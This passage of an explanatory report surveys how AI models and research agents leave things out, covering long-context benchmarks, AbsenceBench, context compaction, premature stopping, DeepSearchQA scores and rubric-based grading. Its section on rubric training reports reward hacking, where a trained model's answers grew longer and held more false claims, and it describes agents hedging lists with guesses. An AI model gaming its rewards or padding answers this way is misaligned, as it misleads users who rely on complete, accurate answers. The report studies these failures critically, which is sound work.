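When GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on a blog that OpenAI may have overcome a persistent problem with long inputs. His assessment seems fair, and it is a good reason not to assume that the best current models fail as Liu's small models did. Still, OpenAI reports the model's highest score across all levels of reasoning effort, so a product that runs it on a faster setting may do worse.

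Newer models are not always better at this. CodingFleet scores Claude Opus 4.6 at 76% at a million tokens, more than twice the score of its successor, Opus 4.7, and describes the drop as a deliberate trade-off for honesty. Neither OpenAI nor Meta gives an MRCR score for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI gives none for Claude Fable 5.1. For an earlier generation, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) lists 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 at 256,000 tokens and 70.0% for GPT-5.2.

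### Counting, combining and paraphrase

In MRCR, the model has to find one item, and the prompt specifies exactly which. The lawyer wants every contract with a certain clause and doesn't know how many there are, so the model can't stop at the first match.

A test called GraphWalks comes closer to this. The model receives a long list of links between points labeled with meaningless codes, and has to explore the network step by step from a given starting point. The answer is a set of points, and overlooking one link can make the model miss several of them. The website Agentpedia reports that in results Anthropic published in June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had an F1 of 91.1% at 256,000 tokens and 79.4% at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 had 85.9% and 68.1%. For comparison, a list with eight of the twelve contracts and no wrong ones would have an F1 of 80%.

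Chroma points out that a longer input in GraphWalks also means a larger network, which makes the task itself harder, so part of the drop is not due to overlooked text. On a simpler version, where the model only has to find the points that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5% at a million tokens. Current models therefore seem good at finding scattered items when each one can be recognized on its own, but less good when finding one depends on having found another. The lawyer's task can be of either kind. A clause that names a change of control is easy to recognize on its own, but the "Triggering Event" on page 2 only matters together with the right to cancel on page 30.

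Relevant text may also share no words with the question. One question in NoLiMa, a test that Chroma describes, is which character has been to Helsinki. The only relevant sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki, so a wrong answer could mean that it lacked this knowledge or that it overlooked the sentence. The model needs outside knowledge of this kind for 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions.

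Chroma tried to separate the two causes. For each question, it wrote eight answer sentences and used embeddings to measure how closely each one resembled the question. In short inputs, the models did well even with the least similar sentences, so they understood the connection. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster with these sentences than with the similar ones. A model that recognizes "beneficial ownership passing to a third party" as a change of control on a single page may therefore miss it in a thousand pages. The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and MRCR scores don't show how much newer models have improved at this, because MRCR prompts specify which request to look for.

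### Noticing that something is missing

The lawyer might also give the assistant a standard contract and a signed one, and ask which standard clauses are missing from the signed version. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) built a test of this ability, *AbsenceBench*. The model receives a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and must list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks use poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to computer code. The inputs average only 5,000 tokens, but the models still tended to do worse on longer ones, especially when the documents were poems.

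The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, had an average F1 of 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 69.6% and GPT-4.1 49.3%. On the computer code, no model scored above 40.0%. Mixtral-8x7B, which has a perfect score for finding an inserted fact in texts of this length, scored only 14.7%.

Fu and colleagues reversed the task to check whether it was hard simply because there were so many changes to find. They inserted about as many lines from the Harry Potter books into the poems and code as they had earlier removed, and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored close to 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. The same models scored about 57 points lower on average when they had to find missing lines.

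Fu and colleagues suggest that attention is the cause, because a gap contains no token to attend to. The attention formula makes this plausible. When a line from the original also appears in the copy, that place can get a high attention score. When the line is missing, the weights still add up to 1, so they have to go to other text, perhaps a similar line. When Fu and colleagues put a marker in the copy wherever a line was missing, task scores rose by 35.7% on average. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since markers would make the task easier for a human reader too.

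Reasoning before answering raised scores by only 7.9% and added about 8,000 tokens per task, more than the whole input. The models may have been writing out the original to compare it with the copy. They also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so omissions may be harder to catch in nearly complete documents. Fu and colleagues suspect that when several missing lines are next to each other, a model can find the first and then continue copying from the original, whereas isolated gaps interrupt it each time.

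The launch pages for GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 don't include AbsenceBench, so it is unclear how far the newest models have improved. An agent that can run code doesn't need to rely on attention for this task, since a short program can compare two documents line by line and find every gap. But the program needs a complete version to compare against, and a lawyer who asks for all contracts with a certain clause doesn't have a complete list. Models seem to be weak without one too. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 reviewed lists of acceptable answers and reported missing entries no more often when the lists were incomplete than when they were complete. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) attributes similar failures in reviewing clinical notes to the same cause as AbsenceBench, that an omission gives the model nothing to point to.

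### When a session outgrows the window

An agent that works for hours can fill even a large context window with search results, documents and its own reasoning. A common solution is compaction, in which the model summarizes the earlier text and continues from the summary. The summary replaces the original text, so the model can't attend to anything the summary leaves out. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that each compaction can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed. In the lawyer's case, the notes on sixty leases might shrink to "leases checked, six contain the clause", with no mention that two of the files were unreadable. The memory systems that Garg and colleagues tested lost details in the same way.

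Compaction can nevertheless make answers more accurate. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open models, with windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, as agents that answer difficult questions through dozens of searches. As the text in the window grew, the models increasingly gave up or settled for a wrong answer they were unsure of, long before the window was full. They did so more often when the window contained many failed attempts. Asking the agent to continue barely helped. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, it lowered the share of GLM-4.7's runs that ended this way from 58.2% to 57.8%.

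Removing old text worked better. The table shows GLM-4.7's results on BrowseComp when the agent summarized its history whenever it reached 32,000 tokens.

| GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp | Full history | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 33.8% | 49.0% |
| Gave up, or gave an uncertain wrong answer | 58.2% | 1.4% |
| No answer before the limit | 0.0% | 41.6% |
| Average number of tool calls | 27.7 | 62.8 |

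The agents searched for longer, and many ran out of their 100 permitted turns. Xia and colleagues therefore see compaction mainly as a way to make the same model search more. On BrowseComp-Plus, a similar test with a fixed collection of documents, GLM-4.7's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 74.4% with summaries, and to 80.2% when the system instead kept only the last three turns in full and deleted the older search results.

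These results don't measure how many details the agents lost. Losing details does less harm in these tests because each question has a single answer. An agent that forgets a page can find it again, and most of what it read was useless anyway. When the task is to compile a complete list, nearly every finding is part of the answer. If the agent deletes the search results that contained the fourth contract before writing down the contract's name, that contract may be missing from the final list, and a higher BrowseComp score would not show this.

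One remedy is to store old text outside the context window, where the model can retrieve it. OpenAI introduced this with GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its tool for programming agents. The model keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next, so it doesn't have to repeatedly compress everything into a single summary. It can also search earlier windows for details missing from its notes, such as a requirement or a test result. At launch, this was an experimental option that OpenAI planned to make the default within weeks. Meta has taken a similar approach. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, the company says that its Muse Spark 1.1 model condenses earlier exchanges itself and retrieves details from earlier in the task when it needs them.

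OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how many details the new method saves. It should help most when the agent's notes show that something is missing, for example when they mention a test but not its result. It will help less when the notes look complete. If they list six leases but omit a seventh that the agent read three context windows earlier, nothing in the notes would prompt the agent to search for it.

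## How research agents stop before a list is complete

An agent can leave a lease off a list because it stopped searching before reading it. This is a particular risk when a user asks for every item that meets a condition, because the agent decides for itself when to stop.

### The loop

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce a web research agent to three actions. It can search, which returns titles, addresses and short excerpts. It can open a page and read it in full. Or it can stop and answer. For a list, the loop goes roughly like this:

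1. Plan: turn the request into conditions to check and places to look.
2. Search, and open the pages that look useful.
3. Collect each item that meets the conditions.
4. Remove duplicates. "The Elm Street lease" and "Lease 2019-114" may be the same contract. If the agent keeps both, the list is too long, and if it wrongly merges two leases with the same landlord, one disappears.
5. Search again, or stop.

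The last step is the hardest, because a search that finds nothing new can mean either that nothing is left or that the query didn't suit what is left. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, count telling these two cases apart among the main skills a research agent needs. For example, an agent that hasn't found a tenth contract can't conclude from that alone that the files don't contain one.

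People also have trouble knowing when a list is complete. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, write that open-ended lists offer "no principled stopping rule". Their example is a question about whether the virtual singer KAF had ever hosted a radio show. One annotator concluded that KAF never had, another found a short series, and a more systematic check later found several longer ones.

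Wu and colleagues also calculate the odds for a search with no clues about where to look. If k items lie at random among N documents, the last one turns up on average at position k(N + 1)/(k + 1). For twelve contracts among 1,000 files, that is position 924. The chance of having found all k after reading T documents is roughly (T/N)^k. After 900 files, the agent has found an average of 10.8 of the twelve contracts, but the chance that it has found all twelve is about 0.9^12, or 28%. Real searches rank likely documents first and do much better on contracts with ordinary wording. For a contract that matches none of the agent's queries, the formula is probably fairly accurate.

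### DeepSearchQA

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Google, built DeepSearchQA to test whether agents can compile complete lists. It has 900 prompts in 17 fields, including politics, finance, science and health. Some have a single, obscure answer, and the others have a set of answers. For one prompt, the agent must list all countries with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data from 2023. The prompts specify a date or rely on fixed sources so that the right answer doesn't change.

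Three reviewers researched each prompt without seeing the reference answer. The team then settled disagreements and removed ambiguous prompts. This should catch many mistakes, but Wu and colleagues warn that any list made by people may be incomplete, so an agent could lose points for finding an item the annotators missed.

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each answer with the reference list. Every prompt gets its own precision, recall and F1, and the benchmark averages these over all prompts. Each answer also falls into one of four categories:

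- fully correct: exactly the right items
- partially correct: some of the right items but not all, with or without wrong ones
- correct with extraneous answers: all the right items and at least one wrong one
- fully incorrect: no right items

The lawyer's list of nine contracts would be partially correct, and the list of sixteen would be correct with extraneous answers, although both have the same F1.

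The table shows some of the first results, from January 2026. The partially correct share is 100% minus the three published shares.

| | F1 | Fully correct | Partially correct | Correct with extras | Fully incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 81.9% | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 79.0% | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.9% | 56.6% | 20.8% | 9.9% | 12.8% |
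| GPT-5 | 73.2% | 59.4% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 19.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 66.5% | 44.2% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 20.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a higher F1 than GPT-5 but gave fewer fully correct answers, so the choice of measure changes the ranking.

### What a high F1 hides

Suppose an agent handles ten requests, each with twelve correct items. It returns six perfect lists, and for the other four it finds nine of the twelve items and includes no wrong ones. Its F1 is 1 on six requests and 0.857 on four, which averages 0.943. Four of the ten lists are missing a quarter of their items, but a reader who sees only an advertised score of 94% could think the lists are nearly perfect.

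The published figures allow a similar calculation for the Gemini agent. Its perfect answers account for 66.1 of its 81.9 points. The other 15.8 points come from the 24% of answers that were partially correct or had extras, which therefore averaged an F1 of about 66%. A list with half the right items and no wrong ones would score about the same. That is one omission from a two-item list, but the lawyer would be missing six contracts.

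Gupta and colleagues call the gap between an agent's F1 score and its rate of fully correct answers the "Last Mile Problem", and they trace it to two errors. Some agents miss the more obscure items, while others find every correct item and then add wrong ones, such as Pluto in a list of planets. An agent can also pad a list with guesses to catch items it would otherwise miss, which the paper calls hedging.

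The paper says F1 strictly penalizes large numbers of guesses, but F1 can reward moderate guessing. F1 equals twice the number of right items divided by the combined length of the agent's list and the reference list. An agent that lists nine of twelve contracts and nothing else scores 18/21, or 0.857. Adding one more contract raises F1 to 20/22 (0.909) if it is right and lowers it to 18/22 (0.818) if it is wrong. The guess therefore improves the expected score if it has more than a 43% chance of being right. In general, the break-even chance is half the current F1, so guessing helps the worst lists most. At an F1 of 0.4, adding an item with a 25% chance of being right improves the expected score.

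The fully correct measure removes this incentive in most cases, since a list fails if it has one wrong item, just as it does if one is missing. That is stricter than the lawyer needs. Four doubtful contracts would help if they were listed under a separate heading, though mixing them in with the others would make the list look more certain than it is.

### Where agents broke off

One task was to list the major US airports that moved up the on-time arrival rankings between 2023 and 2024 and had 77.0% to 81.5% of flights on time in 2024. GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that apparently held all the data, replied that it couldn't open Excel files in the chat, and stopped. The Gemini agent found the same data, went on to other sources, and produced a partially correct list. GPT-5 Pro's reply might still help someone who has Excel, because it points to the data, but it earned no credit for that.

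In another case, the Gemini agent had to find the EU country with the least freight among those that met certain conditions. It identified the right candidates but couldn't find the tonnages, so it estimated them and ranked the countries wrongly.

A third prompt is to list the botanists whose papers are in Oxford's Sherardian Library and who never held the post of Sherardian Professor. GPT-5 Pro correctly identified the botanists with papers there but didn't remove the professors. Gupta and colleagues classify this as a stopping failure. The agent finished searching but stopped before applying the second condition, which made this list too long.

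An agent can also skip a whole source. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a results page from a company that gives developers access to many models, describes a run on a question whose answer was the five universities that placed high enough in three rankings for 2021. The agent never searched separately for the ranking of US universities and named only Harvard and Yale, leaving out Columbia, Princeton and Stanford. It gave its confidence as 55%, which was some warning, but it didn't tell the user which ranking to check.

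### What eight attempts can and can't do

Gupta and colleagues also ran the Gemini agent several times on the same prompts:

| Attempts | Prompts counted as fully correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% |
| 2 | 74.5% |
| 4 | 81.7% |
| 8 | 85.7% |

These tests used 200 of the 900 prompts and compared pass@1 with pass@8, according to Google's launch announcement, *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025). Pass@8 counts a prompt as solved if at least one of eight answers is fully correct. This assumes that someone who already knows the right list picks it out of the eight, but the lawyer would have no way to tell which of the eight lists is complete.

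A real product would have to choose the most common list, or merge all eight and check every item again. Merging would probably reduce omissions, because a contract needs to turn up only once, but it would also collect the wrong items from every attempt. The 85.7% doesn't measure how well either method works.

The attempts tend to fail on the same prompts. All eight attempts failed on about 14% of the prompts. If each attempt had an independent 67.2% chance of solving each prompt, eight attempts would solve practically all of them. Another attempt is unlikely to help if the only good source is a file that the agent can't open.

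### From 82% to 94%, and back to 77%

Scores rose quickly after January. Anthropic published these results in June 2026, in the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5:

| | F1 | Fully correct | Correct with extras | Fully incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 94.2% | 87.0% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94.4% | 86.9% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | 84.8% | 4.3% | 3.9% |

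This is a large improvement, but about 6% of Mythos 5's answers were partially correct and 3.2% had nothing right, so roughly one in eleven missed at least one correct item.

In August, OpenRouter ran the test with newer models, and its best configuration, which used Claude Opus 5, scored 77.0% (574 of 745 questions). That is 17 points below the earlier 94.2%, but it doesn't mean that agents had become worse, and about seven of those points come from the metric. OpenRouter gives an answer one point if it is complete and has no extras, and otherwise zero. This is equivalent to the fully correct measure, on which Mythos 5 scored 87.0%, so 77.0% should be compared with that figure.

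The other ten points come from a different model and a more restricted set-up. Anthropic let its models open web pages and call tools from code, with maximum reasoning effort and a budget of a million tokens. OpenRouter's agents saw only the excerpts that the search engine returned. They couldn't open a page or run code, so they could easily miss a figure deep in a table. The model's exact share of the difference can't be determined, because Anthropic published its own results for Opus 5 in July only as a chart of F1.

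The number of searches matters a great deal. OpenRouter capped the agent at 1, 5 or 25 turns and tried several search engines. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

| Search engine | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 34.8% | 58.0% | 77.0% |
| Perplexity | 38.9% | 64.7% | 76.5% |
| Exa | 33.3% | 55.8% | 70.5% |

With Parallel, the share of complete answers more than doubled from 1 turn to 25, and the cost per question rose from $0.12 to $3.32. A company that lowers the cap on turns to save money will get more incomplete lists from the same model, and users may never learn there was a cap.

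The search engine made a smaller difference. The number of questions varied between configurations, so the half-point gap between Parallel and Perplexity is not meaningful. The most reliable comparison is for GPT-5.6 Sol, which answered all 900 questions with both Parallel and Exa at 25 turns, scoring 73.6% with Parallel and 69.0% with Exa.

Later progress is harder to track because Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 no longer includes DeepSearchQA. The benchmark's questions are also public, and OpenRouter warns that models may increasingly have memorized the answers.

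### All the names, half the details

The lawyer may also want each contract's notice period and whose consent it requires. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tested twenty web agents on 228 tables of this kind about Korean subjects. One task asks for every low-cost airline flying in Korea as of June 2026, with its parent company, launch year, main hub and fleet size. There are nine airlines, and the fleet sizes aren't on the page that lists the names.

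The agents were much better at finding the names than at completing the rows. In one result, F1 was 92.8% for names but 53.7% for whole rows, which count only if every cell is right. Neither more searching nor more spending closed the gap. Strict grading may explain some of it. Free-text cells failed most often, and the scoring program compared text without a judge model, so it may have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. Even so, an agent that stops once it has all the names can leave many rows incomplete.

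### What makes an agent stop

Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for premature stopping in complete records of agents' searches. They ran two models in the same software with the same two tools, search and page reading. GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 20 of 100 BrowseComp tasks and on 75 of 100 tasks from XBench-DS, another set of web-search questions. For MiroThinker-30B, an open model, the counts were 4 and 1. Since the software was the same, the difference most likely comes from how the developers trained the models.

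Persistence helped on XBench-DS, where MiroThinker got 73% right and GPT-5-mini 41%. It made little difference on BrowseComp (17% and 15%), because MiroThinker kept searching with poor queries. These are small models, and most of the questions have one answer. Agents are probably more likely to stop early when asked for a list, since a few right items already look like an answer. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write software documentation, cites an earlier finding that search agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

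Agents can also search for too long. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool deliberately broken to return irrelevant paragraphs. The models whose judgments they recorded called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions. It answered only one of these questions on its own, but when the software forced it to answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 right.

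When the smaller models were told how many actions they had left, they answered on the last one. Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget from 8 actions to 16, and those models answered on the sixteenth action instead and were right no more often. The only thing that made every model stop according to the evidence was a rule, enforced by the surrounding software, that the agent had to answer after five useless results in a row. In both the models that stop too early and those that search too long, what they have found seems to have too little influence on when they stop, so a long search is weak evidence that a list is complete.

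The lawyer's assistant could use a similar rule and stop after five searches that turn up no new contract. But if all five queries are variations on "change of control", they will miss the contract that uses the phrase "beneficial ownership passing to a third party". *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) proposes a rule that accounts for this by tracking how many new documents each search finds, how similar consecutive queries are, and which parts of the question the agent hasn't covered. The agent continues as long as it finds new documents. If it stops finding them while parts of the question remain open, the system steers it in a new direction instead of letting it stop.

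Another approach is to define "finished" before the search begins. In *Don't Stop Early*, Choubey, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system at Salesforce that outlines everything a report must contain before it searches, so that whatever is easiest to find doesn't shape the plan. Each agent then sets conditions for completing its own part and searches until it has met them. On sales reports about ten companies, with only public web search, the system scored 3.99 for coverage using GPT-4.1, compared with 3.53 for OpenAI's research agent and 1.44 for GPT-4.1 with an ordinary search tool. A stronger model doesn't guarantee better coverage, since the system scored only 3.70 with the newer GPT-5.1.

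Conditions like these work best when the agent can check them. It can't check "Find all the contracts", because it doesn't know how many there are. "Open every file in the folder and record whether it has the clause" works much better for the lawyer, because the company's files are a closed collection and the agent can compare its log with the folder to see which files it hasn't opened. An agent searching the open web has no such folder to compare its log with.

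## How written answers leave out what matters

A list of contracts has a correct length, even if nobody knows it in advance, but most written answers don't. Suppose the lawyer asks whether the landlord can cancel a particular lease if the company gets a new owner, how much notice the landlord must give, and what the company would owe. If the assistant replies with three good paragraphs, two careful lawyers might still disagree about whether anything is missing, because there is no list to compare the paragraphs with.

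### Five ways to lose part of an answer

The assistant may leave part of the question unanswered. For example, it may explain that the landlord can cancel with six months' notice but not answer the part about money.

A summary can also leave out a condition. For example, the lease might let the landlord cancel unless the new owner is worth at least $50 million. Summaries have to omit something, and a clause that starts with "unless" can look like a minor detail even when the answer depends on it. The memory notes had the same problem, since they recorded Thorne's hobby but not his threshold.

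Sometimes the model overlooks one of many instructions. A law firm might give its assistant thirty rules, including one that every answer must mention deadlines in the next 90 days. If the assistant overlooks that rule, its answer can leave out a date the lawyer needed, even if it follows the other twenty-nine.

Output limits can cut an answer short. If the software caps answers at 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, and the lawyer wants 200 words on each of twelve contracts, the text stops partway through the eighth, and the lawyer can see that it is incomplete. If the model shortens every entry to fit, the answer looks complete, but exceptions are probably among the first details it leaves out.

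Finally, the user may not have said what they needed. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls these unstated needs implicit requirements, meaning points a well-informed person would expect without asking, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. The paper tests research agents from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity on 101 requests and attributes 45% to 50% of failures to missed implicit requirements and poor synthesis of sources.

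Those agents date from 2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better at using context to fill ordinary gaps and asks a question when the answer could change the result. That should help with unstated needs, though the announcement gives examples but no rate.

### When a short answer is enough

The lawyer may want only "Yes, with six months' notice." A workable way to tell an omission from a justified gap is to ask whether the reader would act differently if they knew what was missing. By that test, the answer should include the $50 million exception if the buyer might be worth that much, but it can usually leave out the landlord's mailing address.

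*Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark*, a 2025 paper, describes a user with sickle cell anemia who asked a Japanese model, LLM-jp-3.1, about pain relief. The model answered the question correctly by suggesting common painkillers, but it did not explain how to recognize a pain crisis, a dangerous complication of the disease, or give other essential warnings. The user hadn't asked for this information but might well have acted on it.

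Sharma and colleagues build this distinction into their scoring by marking each point as mandatory or optional. Most of the implicit requirements that the agents missed were optional. The researchers point out that a score of 60% could therefore mean that an answer has dangerous gaps in the essentials or that it is sound but lacks polish.

### How a rubric score works

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer to one particular question should contain or avoid. Experts write it, and a judge, usually a language model, checks the answer against each criterion. In ResearchRubrics, every criterion has a weight w between −5 and 5. The judge sets m to 1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is then

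S = (sum of w × m over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

One request asks whether social media has done society more good or harm. This is how one answer did on three of the criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers at least five areas of society | +5 | met | +5 |
| Mentions a policy or regulatory response in at least one area | +3 | not met | 0 |
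| Makes blanket claims without citations | −4 | partly met | −2 |

On these three criteria alone, the score is 3/8, or 37.5%. If the judge can only choose between "met" and "not met", the partial penalty disappears and the same answer scores 5/8, or 62.5%. Sharma and colleagues found that model judges agreed with human experts much more often under this two-option scheme, so partial credit seems to add more noise than information.

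OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known rubric test in medicine. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Answers lose points for harmful or wrong content, so a score can fall below zero. LLM-jp-3.1 scored −0.223 on the criteria for completeness.

A rubric checks only the points its writers included. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because its physicians chose and weighted these points by hand, without a stated reason why one matters more than another. *ExecRubrics* (2026) adds that judges can interpret a vague criterion such as "appropriately recommends urgent care" differently.

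Still, most of the criteria seem medically sound. *Position* (2026) used clinical guidelines to check 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional, a newer version of HealthBench built on clinicians' own questions. It set aside 150 that concerned matters such as formatting and found support for about 89% of the rest. But 28 criteria contradicted the guidelines, so an answer could occasionally lose points for leaving out bad advice.

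### Training against a checklist

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the same lists that measure completeness can shape how a model writes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this way on medical and science questions. They then had three leading models compare its answers with those it gave before this training.

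When the judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the balance of the rubrics is responsible. About 90% of the weight in their training rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on verified correctness or on leaving something out. For HealthBench, they put the shares at 76.1% and 22.5%. The 76.1% includes points for disclaimers and formatting, so it doesn't measure completeness alone. An expert can easily list the facts an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way it might mislead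 or ramble.

A careless judge can also train a model to leave out required information. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the judge used for training gave credit but all three leading models denied it. In about a third of these cases, the criterion required two or more things and the answer included only some of them. If a judge gives full credit for "can cancel, with six months' notice" when the criterion also requires the amount owed, the model earns no more credit by adding the amount.

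Training with rubrics can shorten answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the original model's answers averaged 683 tokens, compared with 425 after training on physicians' rubrics and 364 after training on a smaller set of reusable criteria. *Health-SCORE* cautions that a short answer can still exploit the scoring.

Developers may also train for brevity directly. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to include only the context that matters in the documents it produces. This is sensible, but its success depends on whether the grader can distinguish padding from a necessary exception. A grader that rewards short, firm answers and doesn't check the lease would probably score "The landlord can cancel" higher than the full rule with its exception, which is longer and sounds less confident.

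### Do rubrics just reward length?

Longer answers are likely to meet more rubric criteria, so a high score could simply reflect length. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, and each of these six combinations of model and effort level also graded all the answers.

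Lin concludes that the judges rewarded answers for covering more of the criteria, not for being wordier. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 (a correlation of 1 would mean that the longest answer always came first), but they also often covered more. Sonnet 5's answers were on average 2.3 times as long as Luna's, yet the two models had almost identical mean scores, 0.875 and 0.868.

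Lin also found that the exam board's official answer was the part of the rubric that mattered. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answer as well, a measure of agreement among the judges fell from 0.888 to 0.628, and the scores rose.

Exam questions are a favorable case because most have an official answer of limited scope. Lin's writers also weren't trained against these rubrics. Mahmoud's model was, and its answers grew longer. The two results are compatible because a judge may give no credit for length itself, while a model still learns that adding another relevant-sounding fact might earn a point and will rarely lose one.

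HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases according to *InclusionMed* (2026), adjusts scores for length. It deducts 1.47 points on a 100-point scale for every 500 characters above 2,000, so a 3,000-character answer loses 2.94 points. On the original HealthBench, length adjustment can also raise a score. LLMReference's *HealthBench* lists a preview version of GPT-5.6 whose answers averaged 1,764 characters, and the adjustment raised its score from 55.6 to 57.0.

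OpenAI published these length-adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional in September 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI tested the Claude models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, Opus 5 answered in its place, which may partly explain why Fable 5.1 scored below Fable 5. Wrong statements and excess length also lower the score, so Astra's 63.4% doesn't mean that it left out 36.6% of what mattered.

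The length adjustment discourages padding, but it also slightly discourages a model from including anything the physicians forgot to put in the rubric. Suppose the positive criteria for a case add up to 20 points, and one of them gives 5 points for a certain warning. Writing that warning in 100 characters raises the score by 25 percentage points, while the adjustment lowers it by at most 0.3. An equally important warning that the physicians didn't think of gets the same deduction and no points.

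### Three automatic checks for missing facts

Rubrics take a lot of work to write. ResearchRubrics required more than 2,800 hours of human labor for about one hundred requests, and nobody will write a rubric for the lawyer's question about the lease. Dejl and colleagues do without rubrics by measuring what share of the relevant facts in background texts an answer covers, and they tested three ways to do this.

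The most elaborate method splits the answer and the texts into single statements, such as "the landlord must give six months' notice". A language model discards the statements that aren't relevant to the question, then checks pairs of statements for entailment, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. The answer covers a fact if any of its statements entails that fact, directly or through a chain of other statements. With 10 statements in the answer and 40 relevant ones in the texts, the model has to make 2 × 10 × 40 + 40 × 39 = 2,360 comparisons.

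A second method turns the material into questions, such as "How much notice must the landlord give?" The model answers each question once from the assistant's answer and once from each background text, then compares the results. If the lease gives a notice period and the assistant's answer doesn't, the comparison shows the omission. The model only has to compare answers to the same question, which saves a lot of work.

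The simplest method is to give a model the question, the texts and the answer together, and ask it which facts the answer includes and which it leaves out.

To find out which method works best, Dejl and colleagues tested them on answers with known gaps from two datasets, WikiContradict and ConflictBank. In both datasets, background texts disagree and each answer reflects a known selection of them. A good method should not give full marks to an answer that reports only one side of a disagreement. The researchers ran each method with five open models and counted how often the scores matched what they knew about the answers.

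The direct question did best, with 85% of its scores fitting when Llama 4 was the judge. The best result for generated questions was 81%. Splitting the text into statements did worse than both with every model, probably because the model judged each pair without the surrounding context. A manual check of 50 WikiContradict cases gave the same order:

| Method | Outputs with no errors |
|---|---|
| Ask directly what is missing | 88% |
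| Generate questions and compare answers | 66% |
| Split into statements and test entailment | 48% |

The models only had to find a few facts bearing on one question here, which may explain why this result differs from the low scores on AbsenceBench. But on ConflictBank's longer texts, the direct method sometimes failed to recognize the same fact in different words. It also depended more on the choice of model, so generated questions may be safer for someone who can't test several.

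Dejl and colleagues then used the two better methods on 500 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each model received three web texts per question and was told to answer comprehensively. Both methods ranked gpt-oss-120b as the most complete model and Qwen 2.5 72B as the least complete. According to the direct method, they covered 83% and 73% of the relevant facts. According to the method based on generated questions, they covered 71% and 66%. The percentages depend on how finely each method divides the facts, so it makes little sense to compare scores across methods.

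The missing facts didn't necessarily matter to the reader. Someone who wants a simple explanation may be better off without a quarter of what three web pages say. The methods filter for relevance, but they don't measure whether a fact would change what the reader does. They also count everything in the background texts as true, so an answer can lose points for leaving out a false claim that appears in one of those texts.

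### When "not available" counts as an answer

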